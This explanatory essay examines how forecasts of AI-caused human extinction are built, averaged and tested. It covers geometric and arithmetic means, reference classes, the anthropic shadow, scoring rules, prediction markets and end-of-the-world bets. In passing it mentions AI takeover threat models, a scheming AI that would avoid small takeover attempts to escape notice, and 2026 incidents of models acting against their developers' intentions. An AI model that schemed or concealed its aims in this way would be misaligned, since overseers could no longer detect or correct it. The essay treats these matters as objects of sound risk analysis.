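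Bates got a much lower figure because he used a different kind of average, the **geometric mean of odds**. To calculate it for two forecasts, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the answer back to a probability. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 1%. Their odds are 9 and 1/99, so the calculation is

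√(9 × 1/99) ≈ 0.30, and 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23%

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is (90% + 1%) ÷ 2, or 45.5%.

The right average depends on what the disagreement represents. For example, one urn might hold 90 black balls out of 100, and another only one out of 100. If someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball, the probability of drawing black is 45.5%, because 91 of the 200 balls are black and each is equally likely to be drawn. Anyone who sold bets on black at a price based on 23% would lose money on average. The arithmetic mean is also correct for the two experts if exactly one of them is right about the risk and nobody can tell which.

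The geometric mean makes more sense when both experts have imperfect readings of the same evidence and the truth probably lies somewhere between them. If new evidence triples both experts' odds, it also triples their combined odds, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean. But a very confident expert can dominate the result. If the second expert says one in a million instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls from 23% to 0.3%. An expert who is far too sure that AI is safe, or that it is deadly, would have an enormous effect.

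A commenter on Bates's essay objected that his 5,000 results, like the urns, represent worlds we might be living in, so a fair betting price should come from their arithmetic mean. He put this mean at 9.65%, six times the headline figure. With independent picks, the mean should equal the product of the average answers, so Bates probably averaged the survey answers in some other way to get 18.7%. Bates defended the geometric mean only weakly and said his main point was the wide spread of the results.

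The commenter is right about the betting price. Bates's random picks also combine answers from different people, which creates a problem that neither kind of average fixes. In the two-step example, suppose the people who say 90% to one step also say 90% to the other. Multiplying each person's own answers then gives 81% or 1%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. Pessimists about one step may well be pessimists about the next, and reasonably so if the same facts make both steps likely. Bates acknowledged that his results depend on assumptions about how the steps fit together.

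These objections don't undermine his advice to find out which kind of world we live in. He found that the best clue among his six steps was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about a similar question.

### When one alarming model dominates

People can also be unsure which general account of AI is right. *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* has the example of a woman called Harriet who is considering three. In the first, AI rapidly improves itself and almost certainly kills everyone. In the second, progress is slower and people have time to react to warnings, so the risk is 1%. In the third, AI is mostly hype and the risk is one in a trillion. She gives these accounts probabilities of 5%, 70% and 25%, so her total is

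0.05 × 100% + 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 0.0000000001% ≈ 5.7%

Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from the first account, which Harriet thinks is probably false. Doubling that account's weight to 10% would almost double the total, whereas doubling the risk in the second account would add only 0.7 percentage points. Someone who wants to change Harriet's mind would therefore do best to ask why she gives the first account 5%. She may only be able to say that it seemed too plausible to ignore.

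The cosmologist in the title is an extreme case. A journalist asks him how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that will be shut down. He has no idea, but when the journalist presses him for numbers, he says the risk could be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. He gives a 1% chance to each tenfold range, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹. The journalist calculates the average and reports that a renowned cosmologist puts the probability of doom at 1 in 230. The cosmologist is appalled, since his median was 10⁻⁵⁰.

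The journalist's arithmetic is correct. About 90% of the total comes from the top range, where the risk is between 10% and 100%. But the cosmologist put a 1% chance on that range because he didn't know the risk and spread his probability evenly over powers of ten. He probably didn't believe that there was a 1% chance of the risk being that high.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the answer also depends heavily on the lowest probability he included. If he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, his ten ranges would each have had a 10% chance, and the total would have been 1 in 23. If he had continued to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have been about 1 in 2,300. A standard statistical rule for expressing ignorance about a yes-or-no event gives 50%. As with Bertrand's chords, turning "I don't know" into a number requires choosing how to spread probability across the possibilities, and that choice can matter more than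 any evidence.

Mixing models can be reasonable despite the paradox. If Harriet's 5% rests on years of studying AI, a total of 5.7% would be reasonable even though she expects the first account to turn out false. But a figure of a few percent may come from someone who couldn't rule out an alarming story and gave it a small round number.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone with only one account of AI can still allow for the possibility that it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this when physicists were calculating the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

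P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is what a risk calculation provides. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

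Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even this range may understate how often papers are flawed, because many flaws don't require a retraction. An argument can fail because of its underlying theory, the model built from that theory or the calculations. AI forecasts have no established theory to start from, so their chance of a flaw must be far higher than one in a thousand.

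Ord and colleagues were concerned with very low estimates, but they note that very high ones should fall for the same reason. Suppose someone has an argument that AI will cause extinction with 99% probability. If there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound, and a 10% risk of extinction if it isn't, the overall probability is

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.723

or about 72%. To stay above 95%, they would have to be more than 95% sure that the argument is sound. That is a lot to ask of an argument with several disputed steps about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

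The same doubts raise a very low estimate. If a sceptic's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, and the other two figures are unchanged, the overall probability is 0.001 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 3%. Both estimates move towards 10% because that is the assumed risk if the argument fails. The 10% needs its own justification, and that justification could be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed.

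A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, there is a 9% chance that both fail. If either would establish the 99% risk, the overall probability would be about 91%. But many arguments that AI will cause extinction share a starting point, as the three routes in *The Problem* do, so they could fail together.

The formula also applies only to estimates that assume an argument is sound, and a person's stated credence may already include their doubts. Soares says that some of the probability he gives to survival comes from the chance that his whole model is badly wrong, so reducing his 90% again for that reason would count the same doubt twice.

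## What can history and our own survival tell us?

The estimates built from steps all start from an account of how AI will behave. Forecasters often start instead by asking how often similar things have happened, then adjust for whatever is special about the new case. That starting frequency is the **base rate**, and the past cases it comes from are the **reference class**.

A base rate can correct a guess that is far off. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, worries that a very low number would be overconfident, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

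Without a base rate, people seem to rely on whatever numbers are at hand. titotal cites surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2%. When the institute asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million.

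### Mammoths, inventions and asteroids

No past event is an obvious match for superintelligence. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff therefore collected several reference classes and used each to estimate the chance of extinction within 50 years. His averages give more weight to the comparisons he found more convincing.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
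|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the range within a single row can be even wider. The 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of related large animals, such as mammoths) that died out shortly after humans arrived. Counting species instead of genera gives 50%. The base rate also depends on how intelligent a species must be to be included in the class. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. If the class is the arrival of any great ape, the average falls to 50% ÷ 8,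 or about 6%. If it is the arrival of any of about 450 primate species, the average falls to 0.1%.

The estimate also depends on which species we compare ourselves to. Large animals did unusually badly, whereas projections from current threats suggest that about 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century. People breed slowly, as mammoths did, but are as numerous and widespread as rats. Mammoths also had no influence on what humans were like. Freitas-Groff notes that his figures for displaced species might be too high because people can design AI, or too low because a superintelligence might be unusually capable even compared with humans.

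Overall, Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes support a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. They also suggest that AI would take control of between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. Sceptics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with the class it prefers, and some critics doubt that AI belongs to any useful class. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. This is useful, but anyone deciding whether to compare AI to the mammoths' extinction or to asteroids must first decide whether AI will pursue ends of its own, which Carlsmith and his critics were already arguing about.

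### When the count is zero

Past inventions may seem the most natural class for AI, but none of them has caused human extinction. Taken literally, a frequency of zero would mean that the next invention is perfectly safe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a less extreme answer, the **rule of succession**. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

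(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The formula comes from assuming, before the first trial, that every value of the underlying chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It works well for cases like a bent coin, where the trials are alike and easy to count.

For AI, the answer depends on when the counting starts. Researchers have worked under the name "artificial intelligence" for about 70 years without causing human extinction, which gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 12% for the next ten years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT four years ago gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next year and 67% for the next ten. Counting from the first humans, about 200,000 years ago, gives 0.0005% and 0.005%. The 12% happens to be close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, but the calculation behind it used no fact about AI except when research under that name began.

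The rule also assumes that the chance is the same in every trial. The computers of 1976 could not have killed everyone, so our survival that year is hardly evidence of what superintelligence would do.

Freitas-Groff used a variant that starts from a different assumption and gives (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). For 81 threatening inventions with no extinctions, this is 0.61%, the lowest figure in his row for inventions, compared with 1.2% from Laplace's version. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption.

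Humanity's survival so far rules out a high average risk per invention. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a 5.5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. But if each had carried a 1% chance, survival would have been 44% likely, so the record is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. The record also limits only the average risk, and people disagree about whether AI is a typical invention.

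### From small disasters to large ones

Smaller disasters are much more common than extinctions, so a forecaster could measure how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier and extend the trend. titotal tried this using a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

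titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths, and the extension adds about seven more. If the trend curved down very slightly, the result could be 1,000 times lower or less. The slope also varied a lot during the 50 years, and small differences in slope have huge effects over such a distance. An attack that killed 8 billion people would be 8 million times as deadly as one that killed 1,000. If a tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks ten times rarer, the larger attack is 8 million times rarer than the smaller one. If it makes them a hundred times rarer, the larger attack is 64 trillion times rarer.

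AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, so a trend in deaths from AI would be even harder to establish. titotal expects the same exercise to give a very low probability of extinction, but only for today's technology. Freitas-Groff extrapolated in this way to get his figures for AI systems so far, which are at most about 0.1%, and he calls the extrapolation tenuous and a poor fit.

Extending a trend also assumes that large disasters happen in much the same way as small ones. This is plausible for bombings, but a fatal driverless-car crash is not a small version of an AI takeover. The kind of schemer Carlsmith describes would avoid small takeover attempts, so their absence would be weak evidence that no large one is coming.

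*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance that humanity's losses are permanent:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without the catastrophe)

Q is the chance that people avoid every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the catastrophe has a 5% probability, Q is 80%, and there is a 2% chance that people lose control gradually and permanently without any such catastrophe. The total probability of an existential outcome is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.02, or 3%. Records of smaller harms might help someone estimate the 5%, but they contain little information about Q and even less about the gradual route, which accounts for two-thirds of the total.

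The AI incidents of 2026, in which models acted in ways their developers hadn't intended, are more useful as evidence about particular steps than as points on a trend. They bear on whether capable systems do things nobody wants. If such incidents had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for extinction and a 60% chance in one that isn't, Bayes' rule would raise a 10% estimate of extinction to about 14%. The incidents can't settle whether a much more capable AI could overpower humanity, because none of the systems involved was capable enough to test that.

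### The anthropic shadow

Asteroids and supervolcanoes have a far longer record than AI, but only survivors can read it. This creates an **observation selection effect**, a distortion of evidence that arises because some outcomes leave no observers. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) points out that people can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one yesterday, because they wouldn't be here if it had happened.

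Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, use the example of Toba, an Indonesian supervolcano whose eruption 74,000 years ago may have left only about 1,000 people alive. Suppose an eruption like this has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 200 planets like Earth, about 100 would have no eruption. The other 100 would have one, and people would survive on ten of them. That leaves 110 planets with anyone to study the past, and only ten of those have an eruption in their records:

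(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11, or about 9%

The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survives an eruption, no surviving planet has one in its record. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records can't justify any confidence about the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the part of history that nobody could observe the **anthropic shadow**.

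They think the shadow affects estimates that rely mainly on the Earth's own records. Astronomers can partly avoid it by looking elsewhere, for instance by searching for asteroids now in orbit or counting exploding stars in other galaxies.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already avoided the problem for disasters that destroy whole planets. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and people would probably still be here to notice if one had. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them.

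Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed to estimate an upper limit on how often vacuum decay occurs. If it were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would last long enough for observers to evolve on later ones. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space lasted a billion years on average, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion. They combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and ruled out an average survival time of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

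Tegmark and Bostrom also used this to put an upper limit on the risk from particle accelerators. If similar collisions happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature, the accelerators' yearly risk of destroying the Earth is at most about one in a trillion. But they say their limits don't generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction for the shadow. He agrees that survivors' records probably show fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

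A small example shows how. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories, one on which the yearly risk of a supereruption is 1/2 and one on which it is 1/10. Every eruption kills everyone. A year later the person is still alive, so by Bayes' rule their credence in the safer theory should be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or about 64%

After five years it should be 95%. The calculation would be the same if eruptions were harmless and the person had noticed that there wasn't one. The table shows the first-year results for eruptions of different deadliness.

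| Chance of surviving an eruption | Credence in the safer theory after learning that people survived | After also learning that there was no eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 62% | 64% |
| 0% | 64% | 64% |

The final credence is 64% no matter how often eruptions are fatal. Only the source of the evidence changes, from the record alone when eruptions are harmless to survival alone when they are always fatal.

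Thomas uses the same reasoning to explain the factor of 5.5. If people knew that the risk was 50% per million years, they should expect to find eruptions in only 1/11 of the periods they had survived. That doesn't mean people who find eruptions in 1/11 of the periods should conclude that the risk is 50%. Suppose their record covers 22 million years and contains two eruptions. Among survivors, that record is about 15 times as likely if the risk is 50% as if it is 1/11. But surviving for 22 million years is about 79,000 times as likely if the risk is 1/11. Together, the two ratios favour the lower risk by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas thinks the earlier papers used the first ratio and left out the second.

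He also argues that it doesn't matter that people couldn't have observed their own extinction. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. Jill could have discovered that the people of Earth had died out, and Jack couldn't. But both study the same record of eruptions, and Jill knows everything about the volcanoes that Jack knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. This has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack can trust the observed frequency if Jill can.

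An earlier essay on an online forum reached the same conclusion with a thought experiment about a planet where each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green but kills no one. People who live under a blue sky will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their records than the true rate implies. But once they have counted the catastrophes, they can learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

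The essay also responds to the claim that survival can't be evidence because the dead don't observe anything. Suppose there are two guns, one that fires once in 1,000 pulls and another that fires 999 times in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. Keeping the same gun for a second round gives a 99.8% chance of surviving that round, while switching gives about 0.2%, so surviving the first round is evidence about which gun the player picked. A commenter who had defended the shadow later withdrew the objection.

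### What defenders still dispute

Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can argue that humanity resembles the first group. In a universe with enough planets, some will escape disaster even if the risk is high, and only those planets will have anyone left to consider the risk.

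Whether this restores the shadow depends on how people should reason about their own place among observers. One proposal, the **self-sampling assumption**, is to reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers. If the group contains only observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us, every member will find that their planet has survived so far, whatever the risk. Survival is then no evidence, and credence in the safer theory stays at 50%. If the group also includes observers from earlier stages, survival becomes evidence again, because dangerous planets have fewer observers at late stages.

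The forum essay's author considered the narrow group arbitrary. It isn't clear what "the same stage" means, since it could be 4.5 billion years after a planet forms or 100,000 years after its inhabitants start to talk. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) argues that people should use all their evidence, and that the choice of group then doesn't affect the main conclusions as long as the group is large enough. If so, a shadow that appears only in a narrow group is hard to justify, although the paper leaves a full theory of such groups to later work. Thomas avoids choosing a group by holding that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, even when an event affects how many observers there will be. He admits that this is contentious.

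Turchin and two anonymous coauthors defended a limited version of the anthropic shadow in 2022. They accept that extreme versions fail, such as the claim that vacuum decay happens every 10,000 years. But they think some danger may be unavoidable on any planet that can support intelligent life, since asteroid impacts may have helped life to develop. In one of their examples, 10,000 dangerous planets each have a 1% chance of surviving, and ten other planets are completely safe. About 100 of the dangerous planets survive, so most survivors live on dangerous planets that were lucky.

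This is true, but 99.9% of the planets were dangerous before any disasters, compared with about 91% among the survivors. Survival has still made danger less likely, as Thomas says it should. Danger remains probable only because the example started with so many dangerous planets.

Turchin and his coauthors also worry that if the Earth's climate has stayed habitable by chance, it may be fragile, and a fairly small amount of warming might push it past a point of no return. Such fragility could matter when human activities disturb an old natural system. But surviving by luck doesn't always leave something fragile. One reader replied that a tank that has survived a dozen battles because every shot missed is no weaker than any other tank.

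### A hazard with no past

Long survival is good evidence about dangers that have been present all along. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on humanity's 200,000 years of existence. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million as if it is 1 in 14,000. But Ćirković and colleagues, who count AI among the human-made threats, say that we can generally learn little about such threats from deep history.

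The dispute over the anthropic shadow therefore matters much less for AI than for volcanoes. Suppose one theory gives the first superintelligence a 90% chance of killing everyone, and another gives it a 1% chance. Until someone builds a superintelligence, human survival is equally likely under both theories, because they differ only about what happens afterward. By Bayes' rule, the fact that we are alive today doesn't change their relative odds, whether or not we accept the anthropic shadow.

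We have survived a few years of possible danger from weaker AI systems, but this is very little evidence about the risk of extinction. If someone initially considers a 0.1% yearly risk since the end of 2022 and no risk at all equally likely, four years of survival raise their credence in no risk from 50% to 50.1%.

A rising risk is especially hard to detect from past survival. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction starts at 0.01% and triples every year as AI improves. Humanity would have a 98.8% chance of surviving the first five years and, if it did, a 29% chance of going extinct in the next three. After five years, the survivors' history would look almost exactly like that of people who had never been in danger.

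## How can a forecast of extinction be tested or rewarded?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, held experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford says that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Only survivors can score a forecast, which affects both forecasters' incentives and what anyone can learn from the result.

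### When only survivors keep score

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of extinction by 2100, and an organiser promises to apply the Brier score. If the forecaster reports a probability of r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if everyone dies and r² if people survive. The expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r²

which is lowest when r is 0.3, the honest answer. But nobody will be around to impose the first part. The penalty that the forecaster can actually expect to face is

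0.7 × r²

which is lowest when r is zero. Reporting 30% has an expected penalty of 0.063, and reporting 0% has none.

A different penalty wouldn't help. If survivors face some other penalty f(r), this forecaster expects 0.7 × f(r). Someone who thinks extinction is 1% likely expects 0.99 × f(r), and someone who thinks it is 90% likely expects 0.1 × f(r). The same report minimizes all three expected penalties, so their beliefs can't be inferred from their reports.

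Metaculus, a website where people build up a public forecasting record, has had a question like this since 2017. By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and the site's combined estimate was 1%. One user commented, half-jokingly, that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability, because nobody would care about their score if humans did go extinct. A newer question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), stood at 2%, twice the estimate for extinction from any cause, although it had only 76 forecasters. The two estimates are odd together, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a few thousand people could survive the event in the newer question.

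It is hard to know how much the scoring distorts these answers. Even if humanity survives, few people who forecast in 2025 will be alive when the points are awarded in 2100, so many may ignore the scoring and say what they think.

### Betting on extinction

In a prediction market, people trade YES shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and NO shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. No one would be alive to collect on a YES share in human extinction, so the share is worth nothing to a trader who holds it until the market resolves, however likely extinction is.

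Manifold, where people trade with a play currency called mana, has many markets on human extinction from AI. A user of the forum LessWrong, scrooge mcduck, cites "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" and argues that the prices in these markets are more like opinion polls.

The price of YES may not fall to zero, because the people who should push it down have little reason to do so. Suppose YES costs 10 cents and NO costs 90 cents, with 13 years to go. A buyer of NO who is certain of survival would earn about 0.8% a year. If that buyer could earn 4% a year elsewhere, they shouldn't pay more than about 60 cents for NO. The price of YES could therefore be anywhere up to about 40 cents without giving them a reason to trade.

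A trader can still profit by buying YES at 10 cents and selling it at 15 when other people become more worried, but this is a bet on opinion rather than on extinction. Kendiukhov has created markets that are explicitly about opinion, including one on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Such a market can pay winners while they are alive, but it measures Yudkowsky's view.

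Traders have looked for cases in which a bet on extinction could still pay out. In a discussion of the Manifold market on extinction before 2030, one trader pointed out that the rules specify biological humans. If everyone had uploaded their mind to a computer by then, YES holders could collect.

Another workaround is to let future experts decide who was right. One Manifold market asks which estimate of AI risk, made in 2023, the experts of 2100 will consider right. Its creator promises to settle it with a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences. The poll would take place only in a world that had survived, which biases the answer. Suppose someone in 2023 gives equal credence to a theory on which the risk is 90% and one on which it is 10%, so their overall estimate is 50%. Survival is nine times as likely on the second theory. If the experts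 of 2100 know which theory was true and name its risk, the average answer to expect from them is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

The experts could avoid this bias by working out what the evidence in 2023 justified, but they would then be repeating today's argument. One trader also asked the market's creator what should happen to the market if the creator has died by 2100.

### What one survival shows

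At least on the question of extinction itself, only a high estimate can embarrass the person who made it. If people are still here in September 2036, critics will be able to mock Evan Hubinger for saying there was a more than 10% chance that they wouldn't be. Nobody would be left to mock forecasters who said 0.01% if everyone had died.

How much embarrassment a survivor deserves depends on how likely they said survival was. The table compares each forecast with a forecast of zero.

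| Forecast of extinction | Probability it gave to survival | Odds by which survival favours a forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

Someone who initially found forecasts of 0% and 10% equally credible should, after surviving, have a credence of 53% in the first. That is hardly a refutation. It would take 29 decades of survival, with a fresh 10% forecast for each, to count as heavily against the 10% forecaster as a single decade counts against someone who said 95%. (Defenders of the anthropic shadow would dispute whether survivors may use their survival as evidence at all.)

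Human survival may not count against even a 95% forecast of extinction if the forecast is conditional. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict what will happen *if* someone builds a superintelligence. If nobody has built one by 2036, survival until then is no evidence against their prediction, though it may be evidence against anyone who expected superintelligence sooner. A forecaster who wants survival to count should state both the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and the chance of extinction if that happens.

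Low probability forecasts are easier to test when the harm is smaller. AIRO, the dashboard of AI models' forecasts, also covers disasters that cause £1 billion of losses or kill 1,000 people. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe such losses and may learn from them about larger risks. Someone who gives all these smaller disasters tiny probabilities can find out if they were wrong.

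### Bets paid in advance

The Brier score can be made to work for extinction forecasts by charging forecasters before the deadline, when money can still matter to those who won't survive. The organiser could charge each forecaster (1 − r)² today, where r is their reported probability of extinction, and refund 1 − 2r at the deadline if humanity survives. If r is above 50%, survivors would instead pay a further 2r − 1. Survivors therefore pay r² in total, while those who die have already paid (1 − r)². A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% then does best to report 30%, provided they value money equally today and at the deadline.

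The economist Bryan Caplan made a simpler bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. Yudkowsky, who was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record, insisted that the announcement mention his strong preference for the world's survival.

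Let p be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline. Yudkowsky receives $100 and has a 1 − p chance of having to pay $200, so if money in 2030 is worth as much to him as money in 2017, he breaks even when p is 50%. Most people prefer to have money sooner. If he discounts the future by d a year, for reasons other than extinction, he breaks even over the 13 years when

100 = 200 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + d)¹³

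or p = 1 − (1 + d)¹³ ÷ 2. A discount rate of 2% a year gives a break-even probability of 35%, and 5.5% a year gives roughly zero.

Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet doesn't show that he put the risk above 35%. The bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, and no lender could collect if the world ended. If a bank would have lent him $100 at a lower rate, the bank's loan was better for him whatever p was. For the same reason, Caplan regards the bet as primarily a prediction that real interest rates (rates after inflation) will stay below 5.5%. If he could earn more than that from a safe bond, he would do better to buy the bond.

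Caplan also risks not being paid. When the bet first appeared on Econlib (2017), a reader commented that it depended on both sides remembering it and bothering to settle in 2030, and thought this mattered more than interest rates or the end of the world. If there is an 80% chance that the loser pays, Caplan's expected return falls from 5.5% to 3.7% a year.

Nobody else took Caplan's offer until 2026, when he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation in 2030 (Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The bet runs for less than four years, so it amounts to a loan at about 19% a year or more. At a discount rate of 2%, Colbourn breaks even only if the risk is at least 46%, so his bet is better evidence of a high estimate than Yudkowsky's. Colbourn has offered to bet as much as $250,000 with other people, but has found it difficult to guarantee that he would pay. Bets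 of this kind all have this difficulty, because the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the end, while the optimist wants to know that it will still be there when repayment is due.

Caplan adds that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts a 90% probability on extinction within ten years, since they should be willing to borrow at about 26% a year above inflation. But a 10% chance over a decade is only about 1% a year, which would justify paying about one percentage point more in interest than other people do. Even someone who puts the probability at 90% may want to keep a good credit record for other reasons, such as to help them try to prevent the disaster.

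People can avoid most of these problems by betting on an outcome other than extinction. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners stake $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner stake $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20% (60 ÷ 300). Either side can collect if it wins, but the bet is about how quickly AI transforms the economy, and people who agree about that can disagree completely about extinction.

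### Interest rates as evidence

A 30-year government bond is useless to its buyer if everyone dies before it pays out. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected extinction would therefore save less. Investors who expected AI to make them rich would also save less, because they would have less need for savings. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. But real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either AI this powerful was probably decades away or financial markets were badly wrong.

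Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ.

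By this formula, if every investor in the world put the risk at 10% over the next decade, ten-year real rates would rise by only about one percentage point, and rates move that much for many other reasons. At 95%, the rise would be about 30 points. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect near-certain extinction, but they don't help much in judging whether investors share Hubinger's view. High rates would also be hard to interpret, because investors could be expecting either riches or extinction.

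The link between growth and interest rates has attracted most of the criticism. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if growth brings new kinds of goods, people might keep valuing extra money as much as before, even as they get richer, and so would have no reason to save less. Even then, the expectation of extinction would still raise rates.

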